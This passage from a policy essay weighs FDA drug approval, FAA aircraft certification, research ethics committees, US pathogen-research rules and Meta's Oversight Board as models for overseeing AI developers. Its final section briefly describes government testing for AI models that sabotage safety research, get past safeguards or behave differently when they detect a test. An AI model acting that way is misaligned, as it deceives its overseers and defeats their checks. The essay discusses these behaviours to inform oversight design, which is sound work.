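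A hurried official has a reason to approve rather than refuse. Cohen and colleagues point out that outsiders compare agencies by their number of approvals, whereas nobody sees the injuries that a refusal prevented. An overseer of AI would face the same pressure if politicians judged it by how many models it cleared, though after a disaster the pressure could easily shift toward refusal.

Even an unhurried review misses many safety problems. Downing and colleagues found that 32 percent of the 222 drugs in their sample had a new safety problem after approval, with the first appearing after a median of 4.2 years. Only three of the 222 left the market for safety reasons. Schick and colleagues concluded that such problems "are not discernible during a pre-marketing review". The FDA therefore depends heavily on what it can do after approval. As *US postmarketed drug removals* explains, a boxed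 warning informs people of a risk while the drug stays on sale, and withdrawal is for risks that cannot be managed well enough.

### Aduhelm

The FDA often asks a committee of outside experts for advice before it decides on a drug, but it doesn't have to follow the advice. In November 2020 it consulted one about aducanumab, an Alzheimer's treatment that Biogen later sold as Aduhelm. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. With more data, one trial appeared to show that a high dose slowed patients' decline, while the other still showed no benefit. On the central question, ten of the eleven committee members voted that the favourable trial could not count as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain.

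The FDA approved Aduhelm anyway in June 2021, by a different route from the one the committee had considered. It used accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on indirect evidence that it will probably help but requires the company to confirm the benefit in a later trial. The evidence was that Aduhelm removed amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain. Three committee members resigned in protest.

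If the committee's approval had been required, Aduhelm would have stayed off the market until Biogen produced better evidence. The committee's vote could not stop the sale, but it gave arguments to the officials who controlled payment for the drug. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided in 2022 to pay for it only for patients in clinical trials. Most of the likely patients were on Medicare, so few people took the drug. The European regulator's committee recommended refusal, and Biogen withdrew its European application. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it was giving up the drug, for reasons it said were unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

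A negative published review can matter a good deal when someone else decides whether to pay for the product. It is a poor substitute for a veto when buyers ignore it or when the harm falls on people who never buy the product.

The committee should not necessarily have had a veto. Lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, slowed patients' decline in a later trial, and in 2023 an FDA committee voted unanimously that it worked. So the agency's theory about plaques was not absurd, although the experts were right about how little Biogen had proved. A committee that meets for a day also sees less of the evidence than reviewers who have spent months on it. A middle course would be to require the agency to consult its advisers again whenever it changes the grounds for its decision.

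Accelerated approval also relies less on the initial decision and more on the follow-up, so it is safe only if the follow-up works. Of 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved this way from 2011 to 2020, 36 were later subject to some safety action and two left the market for safety reasons, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*. When a follow-up trial failed to show a benefit, the agency had to go through a slow legal process to revoke the approval. Congress shortened that process in December 2022, as *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* describes.

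### Aircraft makers that check themselves

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft in stages. Mark and Scher, who use the agency as one of their models for AI regulation, describe type certification, which covers the design of the aircraft and all its parts, and production certification, which allows the manufacturer to build copies. Each finished aircraft then needs a certificate that it matches the design and is safe to fly.

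A new airliner has to meet thousands of requirements, and the engineers who designed it know most about whether it does. For decades the FAA has therefore let some of them make findings of compliance on its behalf. It now authorises a whole unit inside a company to do this. The FAA and the company first agree how the company will show that the aircraft meets each requirement. The FAA then makes some findings itself and delegates the rest to members of the unit, who test parts, read analyses and sign for the agency while the company pays their salaries. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members in the years around the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that supervised it had fewer than fifty staff.

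Delegation deals with Hayek's problem that outsiders lack knowledge. But it makes the overseer's skill, s in the formula, depend on what the company's employees notice and feel free to pass on.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner from the 1960s. The FAA certified it in March 2017 as a change to an existing design, which focused the review on what had changed. Larger engines altered how the aircraft handled in steep climbs, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor on the outside of the aircraft.

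During development, Boeing gave MCAS much more power to move the tail and made it work at lower speeds too. Some FAA staff knew of the change, but others who needed to know did not. In October 2019, a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that did not talk to each other, so hardly anyone could understand what it meant as a whole. Boeing later admitted, in a settlement with prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided how much training crews would need. Those officials left MCAS out of their final report, and the aircraft's pilot manuals did not mention it.

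On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off the flight-control software MCAS on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That winter, the FAA estimated internally that the fleet would have about fifteen fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day, Europe the day after that, and the FAA on 13 March.

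The FAA had the power to refuse approval before the first crash and to ground the aircraft after it, but neither power prevented the second crash. More legal authority would have made little difference in 2017, because the officials who could refuse approval did not understand what they were approving. By the winter of 2018 they understood much more, but judged that a warning to pilots would be enough until the repair was ready. The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020, after Boeing had made MCAS compare two sensors and limited how often it could act.

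The following month, Congress passed a reform law that kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The agency must now approve the individual members of a company's unit, and supervisors who interfere with them face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings about critical new features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

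How well this works is still uncertain. In February 2024, an expert panel that the law set up reported that some of Boeing's delegated staff could still face retaliation. A month earlier, a section of fuselage had blown out of the side of a MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. No design review would have caught this, because the fault was in how that one aircraft was built. The FAA responded by letting Boeing continue production but capping it at 38 MAX aircraft a month, and raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. The FAA had taken back the certification of each finished MAX in 2019, but in September 2025 it began to share that work with Boeing again, in alternate weeks.

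### What carries over to AI

Drug and aircraft regulators have had decades to agree on their tests. A phase 3 trial compares groups of patients on a measure that the company normally fixes in advance, and the FDA knows from thousands of earlier trials how such results can mislead. Aircraft engineers estimate how often each part will fail and work to a common target, usually one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Nobody has a comparable figure for the risk that an AI model might help someone make a weapon. Unlike drugs, some AI models can also distinguish a test from real use, so they may behave differently in each. An AI overseer with the FDA's legal powers would therefore have less reliable evidence for its decisions.

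These regulators also approve something that stays the same. Every tablet contains the same compound, and an aircraft maker that changes an approved design has to go back to the FAA. A company that runs an AI model on its own machines can change its instructions, filters and tools in an afternoon. An approval would need to state which changes require a new review, and the 737 MAX's MCAS software shows the danger of exempting those that seem small. MCAS looked like a small addition to a familiar aircraft, but Boeing expanded it after some reviewers had stopped looking at it. Developers and reviewers would be tempted to treat a new AI model built on an approved one as a small change too.

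Review delays would also matter more for AI models than for drugs. Cohen and colleagues put human trials at five to ten years, so a ten-month review lengthens the wait by between a twelfth and a sixth. For an AI model that took a few months to train, the same review could last longer than demand for the model. Mark and Scher think approval regulation would be lawful, but they expect that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. Shorter deadlines would help developers, but the drug studies suggest the risks of giving reviewers too little time for their caseload. Safety evidence that emerges after approval would also come too late for many decisions about a model. The median wait for a drug's first safety problem is 4.2 years, and by then a company would probably have retired the AI model, though copies of published weights could still be in use.

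The staged use of powers looks easier to apply to AI. A developer could open a model to a small, monitored group unless the overseer objected within thirty days, but would need the overseer's approval before offering it to everyone. A small drug trial limits harm because a volunteer who reacts badly is usually the only person harmed. In an AI trial, however, one malicious user among a hundred could use the model to harm thousands of people, so the developer would also have to select users carefully.

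Drug-style approval is least suited to publishing model weights. The FDA can tolerate later finding problems with a third of the drugs it approves because it can usually add a warning, narrow the permitted uses or withdraw the drug. Once the FAA decided to ground the 737 MAX, it could do so within a day. An overseer that mistakenly approved the release of weights would have none of these remedies.

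Proposals for an AI regulator modeled on aviation usually assume that the government would need the developers' own experts, as the FAA does. If so, the 2020 reforms are a more useful precedent than the certificates themselves, because they cover who chooses the company employees who check its work and who can punish them. Nuclear and offshore regulators grant permission on the basis of a safety case, so they depend less on a standard list of tests. This approach suits AI, since there is no agreed list of tests for it yet.

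## Research ethics committees

A company that wants to test a drug on people in the United States needs approval from a research ethics committee as well as the FDA's permission. These committees, known there as institutional review boards, are made up of scientists and lay people and are usually based at the university or hospital where the research takes place. About 2,300 of them were reviewing federally regulated research in 2021. Each can veto a study on human subjects, and some depend for their income on fees from the companies whose studies they judge.

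### What a committee may do

The committees grew out of a scandal over a syphilis study. From 1932 the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of African American men in Tuskegee, Alabama, many of whom had the disease, to record its course. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but nobody offered it to the men until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. In 1974 Congress passed a law requiring institutions that applied for federal health grants to set up a committee to review research on people.

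The main regulation is now the Common Rule, which many federal agencies share. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB review of research* (2020), a committee may approve a study, require changes before approving it, or refuse it. It can also suspend a study that breaks the committee's conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. The committee therefore has approval and binding review powers before a study starts, and a stop power afterwards. Approval normally takes a majority of the members at a meeting, and at least one member present must have mainly non-scientific concerns. The committee must also have a member from outside the institution, but it can vote without that person.

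Under *Review by Institution* in the Code of Federal Regulations, an institution's officials may refuse a study that the committee has approved, but they may not approve one that it hasn't. An AI company could copy this rule by letting its chief executive cancel a release that a safety committee had cleared, but not overrule the committee's refusal.

The Common Rule also limits what committees consider. They weigh the risks to the people in the study, but must leave out the long-range effects of applying what the researchers learn. A committee reviewing a study of how to persuade voters would ask whether the volunteers had consented, but not what a political party might do with the results.

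Britain gives a committee similar power over drug trials, which cannot lawfully start without its favourable opinion. But a public health research service runs the committees, the members are volunteers, and researchers pay no fee. One committee's opinion covers every hospital in the study. In the European Union, a company submits one application for all the countries where it wants to run a drug trial, and a country must refuse to authorise the trial if its ethics committee gives a negative opinion that is valid nationwide.

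### One study, many committees

American researchers long had to get approval from a separate committee at each hospital, which made it possible to compare committees' decisions on the same study. In 2006 Lee Green and colleagues described seeking approval for one observational study at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. One clinic's committee exempted the study from review, 10 gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. The paperwork took the researchers about 4,680 hours over 19 months, or roughly 109 hours per clinic.

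The usual defence of local committees is that they know their own hospital and patients. That might explain why they disagree about a risky operation that only some hospitals can perform safely, but it hardly explains why one committee would exempt an observational study that another finds intolerable.

Committees might disagree about a single study because it is unusually confusing. In Britain, Emma Angell and colleagues had three committees independently review the same 18 applications. The committees all reached the same decision on 11 and disagreed on the other seven. The researchers calculated a kappa of 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With so few applications, the margin of error ran from just below 0 to 0.73, so the committees may have been fairly consistent or may have agreed no more often than chance would predict.

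The time a committee takes depends a good deal on who runs it. GAO cites a study of 263 government, hospital and university committees in 2017 and 2018, in which full reviews averaged about 25 days at government committees and 44 at university ones. Commercial committees seem to be faster. Two that GAO interviewed took about three weeks from submission to final approval, against about 18 weeks at two committees attached to institutions, though four committees are far too few to show a general difference. Members of university committees are mostly unpaid and have other jobs. Some of these committees also try to improve a study's design, which takes longer but may produce better research.

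Ethics committees rarely refuse a proposal outright. In Green's study, only one of 43 did. Committees may approve almost anything, they may fix bad studies by requiring changes, or researchers may not submit plans they expect a committee to refuse, just as the FDA's list of refusals omits drugs that companies abandoned early. Because each of these would produce a low refusal rate, the rate alone is not enough to judge a veto.

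Abbott and Grady's 2011 review of the American research found studies of how long ethics committees took and how much they varied, but very little on whether they protected participants. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the two agencies responsible for overseeing the committees had never assessed this either, partly because no validated measure exists. GAO recommended that they look for one. The agencies held meetings and took advice, and GAO has closed the recommendation as implemented, although the Department of Health and Human Services did not adopt any new measure.

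Even a committee that follows its procedures can miss the main risk. Between 2004 and 2009, doctors at 22 American sites gave premature babies either higher or lower levels of oxygen, both within accepted guidelines, to see which would better prevent an eye disease that can cause blindness. Fewer babies in the lower-oxygen group developed the disease, but more died. Federal officials later found that the lead university's committee had approved consent forms that did not mention these foreseeable risks. The officials then suspended their enforcement until they could write guidance on what "reasonably foreseeable" means, and were still finishing it in January 2023, almost ten years after the finding.

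### The sting

GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009) describes how the agency's investigators, starting in 2007, used fictitious companies and forged documents to test whether ethics committees could recognise a bad study. They invented a surgical product called Adhesiabloc and a doctor to test it, and submitted the plan to three commercial committees. The product resembled a real one that the FDA had withdrawn from the market, according to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*.

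Two committees refused the study because they thought it was dangerous. The third, Coast IRB, approved it. BioWorld reported that Coast complained that GAO had falsified professional credentials, and said that no patient in a trial it had reviewed had ever suffered serious physical harm. The complaint about forgery is partly reasonable, since committees normally deal with honest applicants, but the other two committees also received a forged application and refused it because of what the plan would do to patients. Coast agreed to stop reviewing new studies under FDA rules and later closed.

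Three committees are too few to estimate how common such failures are. GAO's other test, which had a more general result, was to register a fictitious ethics committee with the federal government, which accepted it. Officials replied that they did not check whether registrations were truthful, lacked the staff to do so, and did not think it worthwhile. Registration was therefore not a reliable sign of quality, and the government has since added a disclaimer to its website.

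### Committees for hire

Independent committees have no tie to the institution doing the research and usually charge for their reviews. GAO found that they reviewed 48 percent of American drug research in 2021, up from 25 percent in 2012, although the pandemic may have exaggerated the rise by disrupting university research. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92 percent of the research that independent committees reviewed in 2021.

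Federal officials encouraged this change. Since 2020, they have required most federally funded studies conducted at several institutions to use a single committee, to avoid duplicated reviews like those in Green's study. Commercial committees often win this work because they have more staff and meet more often. The requirement was meant to reduce inconsistency, but it has probably also moved more decisions to businesses that compete for customers.

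Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that companies running ethics committees might put speed or profit ahead of participants, though some also said these companies had better-trained staff. The companies try to keep financial interests out of decisions, for example by keeping sales staff off the committees and forbidding members to own shares. University committees also have a conflict of interest, because research brings their employer grants and prestige. In a 2015 survey of committee members at academic institutions, a quarter of those who reported a conflict of interest had voted on a study it affected.

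Inspectors could not determine whether commercial committees are worse than others. From 2010 to 2021 the FDA completed an average of 133 inspections a year. The health department's office for protecting research subjects averaged seven, covering less than 1 percent of the committees it oversaw. The FDA found its most serious kind of violation in 4 percent of all its inspections and in 7 percent of its inspections of independent committees. But the most common serious faults were poor minutes and missing written procedures, which are weak evidence of whether a committee made good decisions.

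The agencies also used unreliable data to choose whom to inspect. One organisation with eight committees had reported its total number of studies for each committee, so its workload looked eight times too large. The FDA reviewed its own program in 2024 and found that independent committees handled about half of the research it regulated but made up less than 5 percent of the committees it had selected for inspection. It now plans to visit independent committees at least once every five years. The health department told GAO in December 2025 that staff cuts were slowing its own improvements.

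### Research on dangerous pathogens

An experiment that makes a virus more contagious, unlike a drug trial, endangers everyone if the virus escapes, and its published results might help someone make a weapon. Training an AI model is more like this kind of experiment than like a drug trial, because the developer doesn't know exactly what training will produce and the people at risk have not consented.

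In May 2024 the US government issued a policy for research of this kind. It relied on scientists to identify risky projects and on a committee at their own institution to assess them, with further federal review for work that might create a pandemic pathogen. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more harmful. He gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

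The new United States Government (2026) policy bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also do serious damage to society. These outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. Scientists regularly adapt viruses to infect mice, so the list alone would cover a lot of ordinary work. Separating the dangerous experiments from the rest therefore depends on the second condition, which requires a forecast of the damage the research could do.

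Projects that might fall under the ban go through several reviewers:

- The scientist decides whether the project might qualify and signs a statement.
- A committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution, with no conflicts of interest in the project, assesses the risks and benefits and helps to write a safety plan.
- A single national body reviews the plan, ideally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation.
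- The agency that would pay for the research decides.

The national body's opinion on high-risk life sciences research is only advisory, although ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), an official summary, presents the body as a guarantee of rigorous and impartial evaluation. The agency cannot fund such a project before receiving the body's opinion, so the body can delay a project by being slow, but the agency holds the veto. That veto covers only public money. Extending the ban to private research would need new legislation, so the policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures.

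Some of the follow-up looks more useful than the initial review. Scientists must stop immediately if their work may have entered the banned category, and report it within 24 hours. The national body may audit up to a quarter of the signed statements that a project is harmless. These audits matter because a scientist who wrongly signs a statement may keep the project from every later reviewer. After a violation, an institution can lose its funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years.

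The policy's critics include the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control and thinks the policy could prove too lenient or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report also describes 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology would rather see investment in safe facilities than a ban on research that could help prevent disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

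The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists. The policy set deadlines of mid-October 2026 for the national body, mid-November for guidance to institutions and mid-January 2027 for the local committees. Meanwhile, work that might pass review has to wait. A government that suspended AI training before it could review training runs would also delay runs that might pass.

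### When the applicant picks the reviewer

Splitting a veto among several committees can make it weaker or stronger, depending on how many must approve a proposal. Suppose each committee catches 60 percent of dangerous proposals, the same invented figure as before, and their mistakes are independent. A single committee lets 40 percent through, but if a developer can try three in turn and needs only one approval, 78 percent get through.

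Requiring every committee's approval can block most harmless proposals. If 43 committees each independently refused a tenth of them, only about 1 percent would pass. Medical research has mostly avoided both this problem and the opposite one, in which a single lenient committee lets a harmful proposal through. Under the older system, a refusal removed only one hospital from a study, and an approval exposed only that hospital's patients. But if one committee's approval were enough to publish an AI model's weights, a lenient committee could release them to everyone.

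The FDA considered making companies tell each ethics committee about earlier reviews of the same study. It dropped the idea in 2006, having seen little evidence that companies were going from one committee to another in search of approval. A wrong approval could do much more harm with AI models, so such a rule would be worth the small burden it adds. A refusal by one reviewer should also bind the others unless the developer changes the model or produces new evidence.

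The US government let ethics committees paid by applicants take over the review of about half of drug research without being able to tell whether they approve more bad studies. The record does not prove that they do. GAO suggests mock studies as one way to test committees. An AI regulator could similarly give evaluators a model with a hidden dangerous ability and see which of them find it and refuse approval.

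## Platform oversight boards

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up its Oversight Board voluntarily, whereas research ethics committees exist because the law requires them. In 2018, amid public anger over hate speech, election disinformation and the misuse of personal data, the company announced that a panel of outsiders would make the final decision on some disputed posts. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020 and now has 21 members, many of them lawyers. It can overrule Meta on individual posts but can only advise on the rules that apply to billions of them.

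### How the Board works

Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), Meta funds the Board through a trust and appoints the trustees. It cannot take back money it has given. Meta helped choose the first members, but the Board now votes on candidates, and the trustees then appoint or reject them. Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in all. The trustees can remove them early for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how they rule.

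A user who has lost an appeal within Meta has 15 days to ask the Board for a review, and Meta can refer cases it finds significant and difficult. A committee of Board members picks the cases, which can take 90 days. A panel of five then aims to decide each case within another 90 days. Urgent cases can go through a 30-day procedure, but the Board needs Meta's consent to use it for a case Meta has not referred.

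The Oversight Board's ruling on whether a post stays up or comes down binds Meta unless compliance would break the law, and Meta has seven days to carry it out. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context and apply the ruling to them if it decides it has the capacity. This is binding review, because the Board orders Meta to correct a specific decision but leaves the rule behind it in force.

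The Board can only make recommendations about Meta's rules or, if Meta asks, give a policy advisory opinion. Meta may refuse to follow either, but it must reply publicly within 60 days. The deadline was 30 days when Fortune (2021) explained the process. Meta can also withhold information if it thinks the Board doesn't reasonably need it, or on legal, privacy or safety grounds.

### Counting what Meta has carried out

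*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), by Board members Yoshino and Lemos, puts the number of the Board's decisions at more than 200. Meta makes far more mistakes than that. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at under 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content posted in a quarter, which could mean more than a hundred million errors. The share of rulings that overturn Meta would not show how often it errs, because the Board looks for hard cases and also issues short decisions on posts where Meta has already admitted its mistake.

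The high percentages reported for the Oversight Board's recommendations measure different things. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) lists 317 recommendations, of which 74 percent were implemented, in progress or described by Meta as work it already did. The Board's five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, simply reports 75 percent of more than 300 as implemented. Meta's own figure, 80 percent of the 326 it had answered by the end of 2025, includes recommendations whose feasibility it was still exploring.

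A committee of Oversight Board members uses public and internal data to check Meta's progress on the Board's recommendations. It sorts the recommendations into seven categories, set out in the Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*. The most useful distinction is between changes that published information demonstrates and changes that only Meta has reported, which the headline percentages do not clearly separate.

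Meta keeps a separate record of the Board's recommendations, in which "complete" can mean partly done. The Board wanted Meta's new research tool to be at least as good as CrowdTangle, an older tool researchers had used to follow what spread on Facebook. Its test was a survey in which at least 75 percent of users said they could reasonably continue such research. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta marked this recommendation complete, citing conversations with users and a list of updates, but no survey.

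The same report closed a 2021 recommendation that asked for figures on restricted accounts by country. Meta pointed to the reports it produces under the EU's Digital Services Act, which cover only EU countries. Meta seems to have produced the figures for those countries because the law required it to, after four years of advice had not persuaded it.

### Donald Trump's account

Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely on 7 January 2021, the day after his supporters stormed the US Capitol, and then referred the case to the Board. In May the Board agreed that the suspension had been justified, but objected that Facebook's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions. It gave the company six months to choose a proportionate penalty. The company chose a two-year suspension and let Trump back in early 2023.

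The ruling forced the company to replace an open-ended penalty with a definite one. But it came four months after the most important decision, which was whether to cut off a sitting president during a transfer of power, and Trump had already left office. The company alone then chose the length of the penalty and decided whether to let him return. The Board had also asked how Facebook's news feed affected the visibility of Trump's posts, but Facebook declined to answer.

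One of the Board's recommendations in the case had a more lasting effect than the ruling. In August 2022, it led Meta to adopt a crisis protocol that sets criteria for stepping up moderation during wars, riots and similar emergencies.

### Special treatment for prominent users

Meta's cross-check program gives posts by prominent users an extra review before the company removes them. A whistleblower revealed how it worked in 2021, and that autumn the Oversight Board complained that Facebook had not mentioned the program when it referred Trump's case.

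Much of the harm from Meta's cross-check program came from its review queue, which a ruling on one post could not have fixed. Posts that broke the rules stayed up for days, and some for weeks or months, while they waited for review. Meta asked the Board for an opinion, and in December 2022 the Board made 32 recommendations. Meta agreed to carry out 11 of them in full, Roth reported for The Verge. Meta later told the Board that resolution time for 90 percent of the reviews opened in the first half of 2023 was 96 percent shorter than in the previous half-year.

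That is probably the best result the Board's advice has had, although the figure is Meta's own. The Board examined the system that mattered, but only after someone else had revealed it.

The Oversight Board still has a limited view of Meta's cross-check program. In October 2026 the Board (Oversight Board, 2026) criticised Meta for wrongly removing accounts of "No Kings", a US protest movement, before the midterm elections. The co-chairs said it was unclear why cross-check had not covered these accounts.

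### The policy changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking program and loosen its rules on hateful speech. It lifted restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill, for instance, and stopped scanning for less severe violations, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the old approach had led to too many mistakes and too much censorship, but the company published no error rates.

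Meta had no duty to consult the Board first. In April the Board responded with 17 recommendations, alongside rulings on individual posts. It could order Meta to remove three posts supporting the 2024 riots in Britain, but it couldn't make it restore the old rules.

Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a table the company updated in June 2026, lists its answers to the 17 recommendations. Meta accepted three in full and one in part, and refused one. It was still "assessing feasibility" on the other twelve, almost a year after its first reply. The measure behind Meta's 80 percent figure counts those twelve as favourable, which makes 16 favourable answers out of 17.

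Meta refused to change how its reviewers interpret the most severe category of attack on immigrants and other groups. Reviewers presume that such a post refers to less than half of the group unless it states otherwise, and the Board wanted them to presume the opposite.

The Board had no authority over this decision. It tests its rulings against human rights standards, but it also has to apply Meta's policies, which Meta can rewrite. In Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the Board's creation, offers an explanation for the change of mood. She says that in 2020 Zuckerberg thought the Board was both the right thing to do and in his interest, but that technology companies also felt more vulnerable to American regulators then.

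Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice before its planned extension of Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts, beyond the United States. The Board was asked which factors Meta should consider in the rollout (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). It recommended holding back in some conditions until Meta could show that it had reduced the risks, and Meta agreed in part in June 2026.

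### What binding review achieved

The Board says Meta has kept its promise to carry out every ruling on a post. For example, Meta restored a Taiwanese government video warning about scams after the Board overturned its removal. Unlike advice, such a ruling guarantees the user a correction within a week, even if Meta's managers disagree with it.

The Board's advice has affected far more posts, though. Meta used to treat the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", as praise whenever it appeared with the name of someone on its list of dangerous people. After Meta adopted most of the Board's recommendations on the word, the daily number of widely viewed posts containing it rose by 19.5 percent, according to the Board's analysts. News events may explain part of the increase. The Board also persuaded Meta to let first-time offenders complete a short lesson instead of taking a penalty. In three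 months, nearly 3 million Facebook and Instagram users started one.

Meta was willing to make these changes. When it was less willing, it could agree in principle and deliver little. In 2023 the Board asked for a way to measure how well Meta protects elections. Meta announced in June 2025 that it had a framework, but in October 2026 the co-chairs complained that it had still not published measures of effectiveness. A binding order with a deadline might have made Meta publish them.

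So the Board could impose small corrections through binding review, but it needed Meta's consent for the larger ones it secured through advice. It could not stop a large change that Meta wanted, and it is hard to imagine Meta volunteering to create a body that could.

### Dispute bodies in the European Union

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act gives users in the EU another route. They can take a dispute over moderation to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Platforms must deal with the body in good faith, but its decisions do not bind them. (The largest platforms also face yearly audits under the same law.)

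One of these bodies is Appeals Centre Europe, which started with money from the Oversight Board's trust. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, the centre disagreed with platforms in about 65 percent of cases where they had removed content under their rules on restricted goods. The figure does not show whether platforms followed the centre's decisions. It also does not mean that 65 percent of all such removals were wrong, because it covers only those that users chose to dispute.

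The centre's more basic difficulty is a lack of evidence. In the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms were unable or unwilling to hand over the content, so the centre could not judge independently whether the suspension was right. Making its decisions binding would not solve this. Requiring platforms to supply the content, and penalising them if they don't, would probably help users more.

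### A board for AI companies

In *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* (December 2025), the Oversight Board called on other technology companies to accept independent oversight. No other social media platform had followed Meta's example in the previous five years. In 2026 several people connected with the Board turned to AI developers instead.

Yoshino and Lemos want these companies to set up bodies with irrevocable funding, whose members would serve fixed terms and publish their decisions with reasons. They would judge the company against standards it cannot change to suit itself, such as human rights law or a charter. A founding member of the Board makes a similar case in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, but is franker about the weaknesses of this kind of oversight.

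Dependence on one funder is the most immediate of them. Quartz (2026) reports that in 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years. According to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, Meta then cut the Board's funding, referred fewer cases and told members that it might stop paying after 2028. In May 2026 the Board announced that new money from Meta would keep it going through 2028. heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* puts the amount at $13 million. An irrevocable trust prevents a company from taking money back to punish the Board for past rulings, but the company can still decline to renew its funding. The founding member would prefer a fund that the whole industry pays into.

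Meta's Oversight Board could not easily take on AI companies as clients. *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* explains that Meta would have to agree to change the Board's governing documents. Members have also had confidential briefings on Meta's systems, and Meta now competes with some of the companies they might work for.

The founding member thinks a body that only responds to individual cases after the harm is "structurally too slow for AI". An appeal at Meta can take about six months to produce a ruling. That delay might be tolerable for someone whose account an AI company has wrongly closed, but a ruling that late would be useless against a model that helps people break into computers. The proposed remedy is a mandate to look for risks early and issue guidance. This is sensible, but the guidance would still be only advice unless the company agreed to be bound by it.

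The hardest problem is giving a board authority over product design. An AI company could easily copy Meta's division of powers, but its board would then issue binding rulings on closed accounts and refused answers, and only advisory opinions on which models to train and release. Yoshino and Lemos argue that AI's "architectural decisions" need at least as much oversight as Meta's posts, but they leave open which decisions would be binding.

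Judging those decisions would also take different people. Human rights law helps a panel of lawyers decide whether a slogan is a threat, but it offers little guidance on how much help with a pathogen is too much, so the founding member wants engineers and public health specialists on such boards. Board members would also need to see the evidence before the launch, and the company would have to delay the launch until they answered. Meta's bylaws provide for neither, and they let the company act as it sees fit on a disputed post until the Board rules.

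## Outside testing and audit of AI companies

Meta's Oversight Board sees a new policy before it takes effect only if Meta asks for advice. Some outsiders see more of AI companies' plans. Government institutes test new models before release, and six employees of a nonprofit evaluator have worked inside Anthropic's offices since October 2026, but neither group can stop a release.

### How the government institutes test models

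The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, its American counterpart, both test models by agreement with the developers. Britain set up its institute in 2023. The US government made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. It updated both agreements and added new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

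Testers study what a model could do for an attacker, whether they can get past its safeguards, and how it behaves when it works alone. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe one of the UK institute's methods, in which a model acts as a research assistant in a simulated AI company while testers watch for sabotage of safety research. The testers also check whether the model can tell the simulation from real use.

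They tried this on GPT-5 and three Anthropic models, one of them an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5. They could read the full chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem, for the Anthropic models but not for GPT-5. If GPT-5 had left a safety task half finished, they would have had less evidence about whether this was sabotage or a mistake.

Developers have some good reasons to attach conditions to access. Testers often need a version of a model that doesn't refuse requests in order to measure what it can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that outside cybersecurity evaluators work with models whose usual filters are reduced. Their tests reward persistence in getting round obstacles and run many thousands of times, which makes dangerous behaviour unusually likely. Anthropic therefore requires partners who run such tests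 on their own systems to follow its security practices.

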